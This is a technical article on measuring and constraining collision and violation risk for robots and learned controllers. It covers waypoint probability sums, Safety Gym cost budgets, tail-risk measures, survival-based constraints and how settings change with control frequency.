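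A one-second step may suit racing. In steady conditions, the entry rate is the overlap probability divided by the average length of an overlap, so h is about right when overlaps last about a second. Two cars 5.2 metres long take about a second to pass each other at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The same formula would underestimate a small risk by a factor of 20 for small drones that overlapped for only 0.05 seconds, and overestimate it by a factor of ten for warehouse robots that stayed in contact for ten seconds.

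The tests suggest that the conversion causes most of the remaining error. Weiss and Behl also ran a version that takes P(t) from 2,000 simulated trajectories instead of approximating it, and the average error fell only from 0.065 to 0.058. That error may be acceptable for deciding whether to overtake, but it is far too large for checking a limit of 1%, let alone one derived from an hourly target. Weiss and Behl note that their method can work with other formulas for the rate, so a designer could replace h with the entry rate.

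Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, skip the conversion. They treat the probability density of each obstacle's position as a rate of collisions per unit of area and time, integrate it over a disc around the vehicle and over the journey, and call the result the expected number of collisions. They check the total by integrating the rate over the whole plane, which gives the number of obstacles multiplied by the duration, or 15 for three obstacles over five seconds. A vehicle that covered the whole plane would be in contact with all three obstacles for the full five seconds, so 15 is the total contact time in seconds rather than a number of collisions. The integral works as a penalty that steers a planner away from crowded areas, but turning it into a limit on collisions requires knowing how long a typical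 contact lasts. Steppich and Gerdts say that acceptable thresholds may depend on empirical data.

### Collisions between checks

Checks at separate moments can also miss a collision entirely. Take a drone 30 cm wide that flies at 10 metres per second towards a post 10 cm wide, with ten checks a second. The drone travels a metre between checks but overlaps with the post for only 40 cm of that, or 0.04 seconds. If it flies straight through the post's position, there is a 60% chance that no check catches it. For overlaps of average length D that begin at random times relative to the checks, the sum is

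expected number of entries × D/Δt

When D is 0.04 seconds and Δt is 0.1 seconds, the sum is 40% of the expected number of collisions. For the shelf, D is two seconds, so the sum is 20 times the expected number at the same check frequency. The additive method is conservative only when most overlaps last at least as long as the gap between checks.

The sum is an upper limit only for the events it includes, and it omits collisions between waypoints, even though many descriptions of the additive method call it conservative. Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs*, say that no waypoint method, including the sum, is certain to overestimate or underestimate the true risk. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) presents a planner that uses the sum and acknowledges the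 same gap. That planner reduces the excess caution by moving risk allowance from one waypoint to another, but it still doesn't account for collisions between waypoints.

Paiola and colleagues found both errors on a single path. They simulated a round robot driving five units in a straight line through the expected position of a round obstacle, with a combined radius of 0.1. The sum of the waypoint probabilities was usually too high, but with 25 waypoints it fell below the true probability. The robot hits the obstacle if the obstacle's centre lies within 0.1 of the path, in a strip with an area of about 5 × 0.2 = 1. Each waypoint covers a disc with an area of 0.031, so 25 discs cover 0.79 and leave gaps along the edges of the strip. If the obstacle's position is uncertain enough for its probability density to be nearly even across a disc, the sum is about 79% of the true value. With 300 waypoints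 the discs overlap heavily, and the sum is more than nine times the true value.

Their alternative integrates the obstacle's probability density along the path and multiplies the result by the width of the strip, so it needs no waypoints. Its overall error was smaller than that of the sum with 50 waypoints. But when they used it to plan routes with a 20% risk limit, it underestimated the risk, and some of the accepted routes exceeded the limit.

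A designer can restore the guarantee by enlarging the obstacles. If the robot and an obstacle never approach each other faster than some speed u, and they collide between two checks, they are within u·Δt/2 of each other at the nearest check. Extending the obstacle by this distance on every side ensures that every collision shows up in at least one check. For the drone, the margin is 50 cm at ten checks a second and 5 cm at 100. More frequent checks reduce the margin but count a lasting overlap more times, so the sum overestimates the collision risk whether checks are rare or frequent.

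In *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, Frey, Steiner and How (2020) describe an earlier method that bounds the probability of a collision in each interval between checks and adds up the bounds. This method doesn't miss collisions that happen between checks, but it counts a collision that spans several intervals once in each. Their own method adds up the probability that the first collision happens in each interval. A path can have only one first collision, so these probabilities can be added exactly, without correcting for correlation.

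The distribution of the robot's possible states at the start of each interval must exclude those in which it has already collided, which makes it difficult to calculate exactly. Frey and colleagues instead weight the original distribution by an estimate of the chance that the robot has been safe so far. Their result approaches the true collision probability as the intervals shrink, and in their experiments it matched simulated collision rates much better than earlier methods did.

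All these calculations need a model of how the robot's position and speed vary around the planned path. A designer rarely has one for a learned policy, but can count entries in simulated episodes instead. The simulator has to check for contact between control steps as well as at them, or a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle without any cost being recorded.

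## Safety Gym: what a budget of 25 costly steps permits

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the standard benchmark in safe reinforcement learning, is a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing whether a policy can stay within a safety limit while it learns. It deliberately counts costly steps, which a planner that adds up overlap probabilities does unintentionally. Researchers usually permit an average of 25 costly steps per 1,000-step episode. This budget limits the time a robot spends in unsafe conditions, whereas an hourly target limits how often it enters them.

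### The budget in seconds

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 tasks with safety constraints. In each, one of three robots moves to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. A step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Unsafe behaviour includes touching a pillar, pressing the wrong button or entering a hazard, which is a circle on the floor with no physical effect. In PointGoal1, a simple robot called Point has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes every episode.

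*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, keeps and extends some of these tasks. It also has tasks in which a simulated walking or hopping body incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In its navigation tasks, the costs of different kinds of violation are added together, so a step with two kinds has a cost of 2.

Ray and colleagues let the designer choose the budget, and 25 has become the usual choice. To convert it into time, we need the length of a control step. The source file *engine.py* sets the default episode to 1,000 control steps, each with ten physics steps. The robot's model file sets the length of a physics step, according to a tutorial from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. If that length is 0.002 seconds, the default in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a control step lasts 0.02 seconds and an episode lasts 20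 seconds.

On that assumption, 25 costly steps take half a second. An hour of simulated driving contains 180 episodes, so the budget permits 180 × 25 = 4,500 costly steps per hour. If each physics step were twice as long, it would permit 2,250. In both cases, costly steps can take up 2.5% of the time (25 steps in 1,000), or 90 seconds per hour.

### Events and durations

Let S be the number of costly steps in an episode, N the number of violation events and m the average number of costly steps per event. Every costly step belongs to exactly one event, so

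E[S] = E[N] × m

The default hazard in *engine.py* has a radius of 0.3 metres. A robot that drives straight across the middle at one metre per second is inside it for 0.6 seconds, or 30 steps. If every violation were a crossing like this, a budget of 25 would permit five crossings every six episodes, or 150 per hour.

The average m must weight events equally, not episodes. Suppose half the episodes have one 40-step stay in a hazard and the other half have ten one-step entries. The average episode then has 25 costly steps and 5.5 events, so m is about 4.5. Averaging the per-episode means, 40 and 1, would give 20.5, and dividing 25 by 20.5 would give 1.2 events per episode instead of 5.5.

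Policies with the same average cost can differ much more than this. The following four all average 25 costly steps per episode, and the hourly figures assume 20-second episodes:

| Behaviour | Events per episode | Events per hour | Violation probability per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 one-step entries in every episode | 25 | 4,500 | 1 |
| One 25-step stay in every episode | 1 | 180 | 1 |
| One 100-step stay in a quarter of episodes | 0.25 | 45 | 0.25 |
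| One 250-step stay in a tenth of episodes | 0.1 | 18 | 0.1 |

The event rates differ by a factor of 250, but a benchmark that reports only average cost would give all four policies the same safety score.

Markov's inequality gives the limits of what an average can guarantee. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some value k is at most its average divided by k:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ E[S]/k

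This holds because the episodes that reach k contribute at least k × P(S ≥ k) to the average. When k is 1, the bound is the earlier rule that the violation probability never exceeds the expected number of costly steps. That rule is useless at an average of 25, since no probability exceeds 1, but larger values of k are more informative. At most a quarter of episodes can have 100 or more costly steps, and at most a tenth can have 250 or more. These are the shares in the last two rows of the table.

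An episode has only 1,000 steps, so a policy that averages 25 costly steps per episode must have a violation in at least 2.5% of its episodes, and may have one in every episode. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1% through the average number of costly steps alone, the budget would have to be 0.01 costly steps per episode.

Ray and colleagues justify using the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, by arguing that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". They acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. Their claim is reasonable if each second in a hazard is about equally dangerous, but it fails for collisions, where most of the harm happens on first contact.

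### Costs in the worst tenth of episodes

Real policies can be nearly as uneven as the last row of the table. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with new layouts and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes, a measure called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget of 25.

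No algorithm was tail-safe on any of the tasks. On PointGoal1, where they tested all five, the averages over three or four training runs were:

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
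| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a tenth of the episodes at 139 each contribute 13.9 to the average of 19, so the remaining episodes averaged 5.7. CPO is designed to keep the policy within its budget at every update, and it was the only algorithm here to meet the limit on average. However, it collected about a ninth of the reward that the three best-performing algorithms did, so the robot did very little of its task.

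On another task, PointPush1, a method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. The worst tenth cannot average more than ten times the overall mean, because costs cannot be negative, so the ratio of 10.2 that they report presumably comes from rounding down a mean of about 20.4. In that case, practically all the cost fell in a tenth of the episodes.

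Such unevenness makes short tests unreliable. A policy that spends 250 steps in a hazard in one episode out of ten has a 35% chance of incurring no cost in ten test episodes. Even with 100 episodes, the standard error of its average cost is 7.5, which is too large to distinguish an average of 25 from one of 30.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to reduce the tail with four kinds of stricter constraint, including one modelled on Sauté. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the reward towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. The speed-limit tasks were easier. Their own method was tail-safe in every training run on three of four of these tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. Training a standard algorithm with a budget of 10 or 5 also produced tail-safe policies on the two speed tasks where they tried it, but they ran each setting only once.

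They suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A hopping robot can slow down and still make progress, whereas a robot in a cluttered room may be unable to find a safe route. To examine this, they ran PointGoal1 with one, four and eight hazards. The reward barely changed, but the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177.

The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern. It kept 94% of episodes within budget, compared with 90% for one hazard, yet the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 116. At least four of those ten episodes cost no more than 25 each, so the other six must have averaged at least 177. The run's reward was slightly negative, so the robot may have stopped making progress while inside a hazard. With only one training run for each number of hazards, the test cannot separate the effect of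 clutter from luck.

An hourly target is also an average, so a large tail does not by itself break it. CVaR has the same ambiguity as the mean, because a cost of 139 could come from one long stay or 139 brief entries. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cost over time show that violations accumulated through much of the worst navigation episodes, but a designer would still have to count the entries.

### Measuring the longest stay

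Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected total cost treats rare severe violations the same as frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) during training. EMCC is the length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode, averaged over episodes.

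EMCC is useful when harm builds up during a single exposure. A gripper that touches a hot pipe for 0.02 seconds 25 separate times may be undamaged, while one that holds on for half a second may melt. Both have 25 costly steps, but their EMCC values are 1 and 25.

EMCC is still an average over episodes. The policy with one 25-step stay in every episode, the one with a 100-step stay in a quarter of episodes and the one with a 250-step stay in a tenth all have an EMCC of 25. Averaging only the worst tenth of episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming do for total cost, would give them values of 25, 100 and 250. EMCC also ignores repetition, since ten 25-step stays in an episode count the same as one.

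A designer who wants to limit EMCC rather than just report it can turn it into a step cost by charging 1 at each step where the current stay sets a new record length for the episode. These charges add up to the length of the longest stay. The policy's state then has to include the length of the current stay and the record so far.

### Survival instead of a running total

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the budget with a requirement to survive. Each step has a probability of continuing,

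α = exp(−wc)

where c is the step's cost and w sets how severe a violation is. A safe step continues for certain. With w at 0.9, the value the method reaches in its Safety-Gymnasium tests, one costly step leaves a 41% chance of survival and five leave about 1%. The chances multiply, so the survival probability after a total cost of G is exp(−wG). Rewards count only to the extent that the run has survived.

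The discount factor γ implies a random stopping time, on average about 100 steps into the task when γ is 0.99. The constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving until that time. In the strictest version of the method, any violation ends survival, so the constraint exactly limits the probability of a violation before the stopping time.

With w at 0.9, the same calculation over complete episodes gives a survival probability of 0.75 for the policy with a 100-step stay in a quarter of episodes, and 0.9 for the policy with a 250-step stay in a tenth of episodes. The two policies that violate in every episode almost never survive. The survival probability is therefore close to one minus the violation probability, and the length of a long stay hardly affects it.

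This is also why survival cannot replace a cost budget in general. Milosevic and colleagues prove it with an agent that makes only one decision, which costs either nothing or some large amount M. If w is 1 and the agent incurs the cost with a probability of about 0.1, an M of 10 gives a survival probability of 0.9 and an expected cost of 1. Raising M to 1,000 leaves the survival probability at 0.9 but raises the expected cost to 100. The expected cost grows without limit as M increases, and keeping survival at exactly 0.9 takes only a tiny adjustment to the 0.1.

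The two measures agree in one special case. If the total cost by the random time follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, then the expected discounted cost is τ and

survival probability = 1/(1 + wτ)

For a given w, the discounted budget determines the minimum survival probability, and vice versa. If the costs are evenly spread, 25 costly steps per episode correspond to a discounted budget of 2.5. With w at 0.9, the policy would then need a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + 0.9 × 2.5), or about 0.31.

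The special case is of little use for industrial targets. It requires the cost before the random time to have an exponential distribution. Such a cost is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every run must include a violation before that time. But a policy near a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would have zero cost in almost all runs. When Milosevic and colleagues checked policies trained without constraints, two speed tasks came closest to the required distribution. On a PointGoal task, only 13% of episodes had any cost, and they called the check inconclusive.

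Their test results differ between speed and navigation tasks, as Tetteh and Fleming's did. With a limit of 25 costly steps, both versions of the survival method averaged 3.5 or fewer on all four speed tasks. After a million training steps, they averaged 58 and 60 on PointGoal and more than 300 on CarButton, where a wheeled robot has to press buttons. With three million training steps, one version's PointGoal average fell to 23.3.

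### Changing what the cost counts

The most direct way to enforce an hourly target is to assign a cost only when the agent enters an unsafe condition and set the budget to λT. Safety Gym reports costs at every step, so a program can detect an entry by checking whether the cost has just changed from 0 to 1.

With this rule, though, the robot has no incentive to leave a hazard. Once its entry has been counted, it can stay for the rest of the episode at no further cost, whereas if it leaves, it might have to enter again. Small movements can also inflate the count. A robot that wobbles across the edge of a hazard ten times in a second has ten entries, although an accident investigator would probably record one. The designer can require the robot to stay outside the hazard for a full second, for example, before another entry counts, but then the state has to include a timer.

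Counting only the first violation in an episode limits the probability of a violation but does not penalize later ones, so the policy learns to take shortcuts through hazards once it has entered one. A deployed robot whose violation flag stays set for an eight-hour shift could behave this way for hours.

Ending the episode at the first violation removes the allowance for unpenalised violations. OmniSafe, by Ji and colleagues, includes early-termination versions of PPO and TRPO, which would end the episode at the first costly step if the limit were set to 1. The policy then gets no training in how to recover after a robot enters a hazard, and on a real factory floor somebody may be standing beside the robot. When rewards are negative, the policy can also learn to end episodes early. For example, a robot that loses a point every second could enter a hazard to stop the losses.

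The designer can restore some practice at escaping hazards by starting a share of training episodes inside one and not counting that first violation. Alternatively, in one version of the method by Milosevic and colleagues, a violation reduces the credit for later rewards but the simulation continues, so the robot still experiences what comes next. The critic also values each state without regard to earlier violations, so a robot inside a hazard can still improve its prospects by getting out.

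Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, directly constrain the probability that an episode has zero cost. The designer sets a minimum for this probability and the confidence required that the policy meets it. After each episode, the learner updates its confidence from the counts of safe and unsafe episodes so far. It focuses on reward when confidence is high and on safety when confidence is low.

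Belzner and Wirsing's formula requires 298 episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of episodes are safe. A target of 10⁻⁵ per hour permits a violation probability of about 5.6×10⁻⁸ in a 20-second episode, and checking it would take about 54 million safe episodes. The constraint also treats an episode with one costly step the same as one with 1,000. Belzner and Wirsing partly compensate by training on the summed cost, because it gives the learner more detail than pass or fail. Training therefore favors shorter violations even before the policy can avoid them.

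### When counting steps is right

For some dangers, the time spent in an unsafe condition is the right thing to count. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel use and total exposure as natural uses for a cumulative budget. Radiation is an example, since ten one-minute exposures give roughly the same total dose as one ten-minute exposure.

Time also matters when the harm depends on a second event, as with a hidden fault in an aircraft's backup pump. Suppose a cleaning robot sometimes blocks a fire exit, which does harm only if there is a fire at that moment. If the building has a fire once in 20 years on average, or 5.7×10⁻⁶ times per hour, and the robot blocks the exit 2.5% of the time, then a fire coincides with a blocked exit 1.4×10⁻⁷ times per hour. This calculation uses only the share of costly steps, so the result is the same whether the robot blocks the exit once a day for 36 minutes or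 for one second in every 40, provided fires are unrelated to the robot's schedule and very short compared with each blockage. In practice an evacuation takes several minutes, so frequent brief blockages would interfere with more fires than the calculation suggests.

Many robots need limits on both entries and costly steps. The constrained decision process that Ray and colleagues use can include both, because it allows several costs, each with its own budget. The usual budget of 25 costly steps would have no effect beside an industrial limit on entries. At 5.6×10⁻⁸ entries per 20-second episode, a robot would average only 5.6×10⁻⁵ costly steps per episode even if every stay lasted the whole episode. To allow for stays of about half a second, or 25 steps, the designer would set the costly-step budget to 25 times the entry budget, or 1.4×10⁻⁶ costly steps per episode.

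## Changing how often a learned controller acts

A budget of 25 costly steps permits twice as much unsafe time if each control step lasts twice as long. Designers change the length of a control step for many reasons, such as a faster computer, a slower camera or better training results. In simulation they often use action repeat, which holds each action for several simulation steps before the policy chooses again. *DMWM* (2025), which presents a method for learning to predict the environment, sets the action repeat separately for each task, from 2 for a walking robot to 8 for swinging up a pole on a cart. Those tasks have no safety budget. In a task with one, changing the control frequency can change both how much unsafe time the budget permits and how often the robot gets into danger.

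### A benchmark rerun with slower control

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) introduced Safe SLAC, an algorithm that learns from camera images, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. In their Safety Gym tests, each action lasts two simulation steps, the program adds up the costs of both, and the budget is the usual 25 per episode. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Safe SLAC as a baseline in *PIGDreamer*, where they held each action for four simulation steps and listed a cost limit of 2.0.

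The lower limit matches the one in an earlier rerun of Safe SLAC and is not a conversion for the slower control. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reduced the limit from 25 to 2 in that rerun so that Safe SLAC would have the same limit as the paper's own method, which needed a limit slightly above zero because its learned cost model can predict small costs even in safe states. Huang and colleagues write that they changed only the action repeat, but their table also has SafeDreamer's lower limit and longer training sequences.

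If the program adds up costs over the held steps, the limit needs no conversion. An episode still has 1,000 simulation steps, and a 40-step stay in a hazard adds 40 to the total cost whether the policy makes 20 decisions during it or 10. Huang and colleagues do not say how their rerun adds up costs. If it keeps the original method, a limit of 2.0 permits an average of two costly simulation steps per episode. If it records at most one cost per decision, the same limit permits an average of up to eight.

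This mistake is easy to make with general-purpose software. The *Action Repeat* wrapper in ManiSkill, a robot simulation library, adds up the rewards over the held steps. Safety Gym returns cost separately from reward, so a wrapper that adds up only rewards and passes on the rest of the last step's output would lose the earlier steps' costs.

Both reruns kept the discount factors at 0.99 for rewards and 0.995 for costs. At 0.995, the random stopping time described earlier averages 200 decisions, which is 400 simulation steps when each action lasts two steps and 800 when it lasts four. A cost 400 simulation steps ahead therefore has a weight of 0.61 with four-step actions, up from 0.37 with two-step actions. Squaring the cost factor, to about 0.990, would have kept the original weights. Safe SLAC adjusts its penalty from undiscounted episode totals, so the limit still means the same thing,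 but the critic gives distant costs more weight.

Safe SLAC's learned model also treats cost as binary. When an action is held for four steps, the summed cost can range from 0 to 4, and a binary prediction cannot distinguish a brief contact from a long one.

Safe SLAC did poorly in the later rerun, failing two of the five tasks and often exceeding the limit. This is weak evidence about slow control, because the limit and the training sequences had also changed. *SafeDreamer* explains the change to four steps by citing the benefits of a "more rapid update rate". This is puzzling, since a policy that holds its actions longer acts less often.

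### Converting the settings

Suppose a designer multiplies the control frequency by k without changing the episode's length in seconds. The table converts a 50-second task from 20 to 100 decisions per second, so k is 5. The target is 10⁻⁶ violation events per hour.

| Setting | Rule | At 20 per second | At 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | × k | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Budget in costly steps | × k | 25 | 125 |
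| Permitted share of costly steps | unchanged | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Budget in violation events | unchanged | 1.39×10⁻⁸ | 1.39×10⁻⁸ |
| Permitted event probability per step | ÷ k | 1.39×10⁻¹¹ | 2.78×10⁻¹² |
| Discount factor | γ^(1/k) | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Discounted budget in costly steps | × about k | 2.5 | 12.5 |

A budget of 25 costly steps at 20 Hz and a budget of 125 at 100 Hz both allow the robot 1.25 seconds in an unsafe condition. If the designer kept the budget at 25 after raising the frequency to 100 Hz, the robot would have only 0.25 seconds. Keeping a budget of 125 when the frequency drops from 100 Hz to 20 Hz is more dangerous, because it allows 6.25 seconds, an eighth of the episode.

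The rule for the discount factor gives a cost at a given time in the future the same weight however often the controller acts. At 20 decisions a second, a cost one second ahead has a weight of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. At 100 decisions a second, the same delay is 100 steps, so a discount factor of 0.998 keeps the weight at 0.82, whereas 0.99 would reduce it to 0.37.

The designer has to change the discount factor and the discounted budget together. Changing only the factor leaves the budget at 2.5 and lowers the share of steps at which costs are permitted from 2.5% to 0.5%, while changing only the budget raises that share to 12.5%. Changing neither keeps the share at 2.5% but shortens the average stopping time from five seconds to one.

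Stating everything in physical time from the start is simpler. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) defines the discount factor per unit of time, raises it to the power of the control step's length δ, and multiplies the reward rate by δ. A designer can treat cost the same way by charging each unsafe step its length in seconds instead of 1. The budget is then 1.25 seconds at any frequency. A cost for entering an unsafe condition should stay at 1, because an entry has no duration.

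Penalty weights also need converting. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches, whatever the control frequency, and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. At five times the frequency, the same behaviour earns the same reward but incurs five times the cost, so the weight μ in PPO-Lagrangian must be a fifth as large to keep the same balance. The gap between cost and budget, J − d, is also five times as large, so the designer must divide the adjustment rate η by 25 for μ to follow the same course at a fifth of its old size. Measuring cost in seconds makes both corrections unnecessary.

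The episode-length setting in SafeDreamer's planner also depends on how often the controller acts. The planner predicts the cost over the next 15 decisions, divides by 15, multiplies by the episode length and accepts the plan only if the result is below the limit. The paper's pseudocode counts the episode length in decisions. With four simulation steps per decision, a 1,000-step episode has 250 decisions. If the limit is 2, the planner therefore accepts only plans with a predicted cost below 2 × 15/250 = 0.12. Entering 1,000 instead of 250 would lower this threshold to 0.03. Either threshold rules out any plan in which the model confidently predicts even one costly step.

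### Errors per hour and errors per decision

Converting the settings keeps the target the same, but the robot's actual hazard rate may still change with decision frequency. If the danger comes entirely from outside, as when a forklift backs into a parked robot, the hourly rate stays the same and the probability per decision falls as decisions become more frequent.

Repeatable mistakes behave in much the same way. If a controller always produces the same wrong output for a particular half-open glass door, running it faster repeats that output more times on each approach, but it still has one accident per such door.

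Other errors occur afresh at each decision. Suppose a policy picks its actions partly at random and has a 10⁻⁹ chance, at every decision, of opening its gripper and dropping a load on somebody. For an error probability q per decision and f decisions a second, the hourly rate is

λ = 3,600 × f × q

If a controller fails with probability q = 10⁻⁹ per decision, its failure rate is 3.6×10⁻⁵ per hour at 10 decisions a second and 3.6×10⁻⁴ per hour at 100. To keep the hourly rate from rising at the higher frequency, the designer would have to reduce q to 10⁻¹⁰. If a report gives only the failure probability per decision, readers can't tell which of these hourly rates applies, and the two differ by a factor of ten.

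The next decision can often correct a steering error, but it cannot undo a dropped load. Suppose a robot picks the wrong direction in one decision out of 1,000 and has an accident only if it steers the wrong way for a tenth of a second. At 10 decisions a second, a single error causes an accident, so the robot has 36 accidents an hour. At 20 decisions a second, an accident takes two errors in a row. If the errors are independent, doubling the frequency reduces the rate by a factor of 500, to about 72,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.07 accidents an hour.

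That improvement depends on errors being independent from one image to the next. If fog on the camera causes the error, the second image is as bad as the first, and the hourly rate depends mainly on how often fog appears.

Park and colleagues describe a related effect on exploration, the random variation that lets a policy discover better actions. They compare two-dimensional random walks over the same physical time and note that frequent small moves make it harder to get far from the start. Suppose a robot's sideways velocity has random noise with a standard deviation σ, redrawn at every control step. After a time T, the noise has shifted the robot by a distance with a standard deviation of

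σ√(T·Δt)

With σ at 0.5 metres per second and T at 10 seconds, the standard deviation of the robot's position is 50 cm at 10 decisions a second and 16 cm at 100. If a wall stands 50 cm to one side, the chance that the robot's random motion would put it beyond the wall's position after ten seconds is 16% at 10 decisions a second and 0.08% at 100. Park and colleagues treat the smaller range of motion as an obstacle to learning, but it makes the robot safer near a wall.

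### Reacting late

Slow control also delays the robot's response to surprises. If something changes between two decisions, the policy cannot respond until the next one, half a control step later on average and a full step later at worst. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and makes 10 decisions a second travels up to 20 cm before it can react.

A simple model shows how this affects the hazard rate. Once in 1,000 hours, somebody steps into the robot's path at a distance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 metres. The robot needs one metre to brake from 2 metres per second, plus the distance it covers before its next decision, which averages 1/f metres. The collision rate is then

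λ = 10⁻³ × (1 + 1/f)/5

As f increases, the rate approaches 2×10⁻⁴ per hour, which comes from people who step out within the braking distance. No control frequency can prevent those collisions, although a lower speed could. Adding an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per decision gives these totals, in units of 10⁻⁴ per hour:

| Decisions per second | Too close to brake | Late reaction | Errors per decision | Total |
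|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 3.60 | 5.60 |

The total is a + b/f + cf, which is lowest when f is √(b/c), here about 24 decisions a second. Real values of b and c are hard to obtain, and c may be close to zero for a policy with no fresh randomness. The model still shows why a single measurement at one frequency cannot predict the rate at another. Between 10 and 100 decisions a second, the total barely changes, although b/f falls tenfold and cf rises tenfold.

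Slower control helps a planner that looks ahead a fixed number of decisions, because each decision covers more time. If a simulation step lasts 0.02 seconds, SafeDreamer's 15 decisions cover 0.6 seconds with two steps per action and 1.2 seconds with four. *SafeDreamer* acknowledges that the planner may fail to avoid a hazard beyond this range. Holding actions longer allows the planner to detect such hazards earlier but makes it slower to respond to anything it did not predict. A designer who raises the control frequency should increase the number of decisions the planner looks ahead in proportion, so each decision requires more computation and must be made in less time.

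A policy can also act rarely and still react quickly if something checks the situation between decisions. Some earlier methods let the policy choose both an action and how long to hold it. One of these, FiGAR, allows up to 30 repeats in its standard example. During the longest hold, the policy cannot change its action for 0.24 seconds at 0.008 seconds per step, the length used in a common simulated hopping task, or for 1.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step.

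Park and colleagues replaced the fixed duration with a region around the current state. Their policy outputs an action and the size of this region, and the robot repeats the action until its state leaves the region. A gust of wind or a push that moves the state outside the region triggers a new decision immediately. On eight simulated tasks, with and without added randomness, step length had little effect on the method's performance, and the method outperformed a version of FiGAR. The comparison measured only reward, so it gives no violation rate. The method also responds only to disturbances that appear in the measured state, so a person whom the sensors miss does not end the action.

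Variable action durations make a cost per decision especially unreliable. If the program records a cost of at most 1 per decision, a policy that chooses its own durations can cross a hazard in one 30-step action and incur a cost of 1 instead of 30. The program has to add up the cost over every held step and discount by elapsed time, as FiGAR does for rewards.

### Safety guarantees for a sampled controller

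Some control methods keep a system out of danger at every step, but many of their proofs assume a controller that responds continuously. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a real controller may not be able to respond immediately to a developing violation. An earlier version of their algorithm assumed a control step of almost zero, and they extended it to steps of any length.

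Their algorithm is a safeguard that checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if necessary. It uses a safety index, φ, which rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster. Including speed matters because a fast vehicle may be unable to stop even though it has not hit anything yet. At each decision the safeguard looks for an action that satisfies

φ(next) ≤ max(φ(now) − η, 0)

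where η is a fixed amount, unrelated to the η for penalty weights. If φ is 0.3 and η is 0.1, the next value can be at most 0.2. Once φ is at or below 0.1, the next value can be at most zero, and from then on the robot has to stay in the safe region. The safeguard does not need equations for the robot's motion. It tries actions in a simulator, which predicts the state at the next decision.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe region never leaves it and that, with an additional procedure, a robot that starts outside returns within a finite time. The proof depends on the step length because each prediction has to cover a whole control step, so a designer who changes the control frequency has to check the index again. The guarantee covers only the states at successive decisions, so the designer also has to rule out collisions between them.

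The proof assumes that the robot and obstacles are circles on a flat floor, and that speeds, accelerations and turning rates stay within known bounds. It also assumes that the robot can always produce any combination of acceleration and turning within those bounds, and that the simulator predicts the next state exactly. If these assumptions hold, the hazard rate for collisions is zero at any control frequency. The remaining risk comes from situations that break an assumption, such as a wet floor or a child who runs faster than the designer expected. The proof gives no rate for these situations, so a designer with an hourly target still has to estimate one. Longer steps make them more harmful, because the robot acts on an outdated prediction for longer.

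In Safety Gym, the safeguard had no violations during training, and the policies earned about 95% as much reward as leading methods. A million steps of 0.02 seconds last 5.6 hours, and going that long without a violation shows with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.54 per hour.

### Retraining at a new frequency

A policy trained at one frequency may not work at another, because the effect of an action depends on how long the action lasts. The designer usually has to retrain the policy, and training becomes harder as steps get shorter.

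Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO and TRPO, adjust the policy in the direction that seems to increase reward, estimated from sample episodes. Park and colleagues prove that in a random environment the variance of this estimate is at least

T·c/(δ·σ²)

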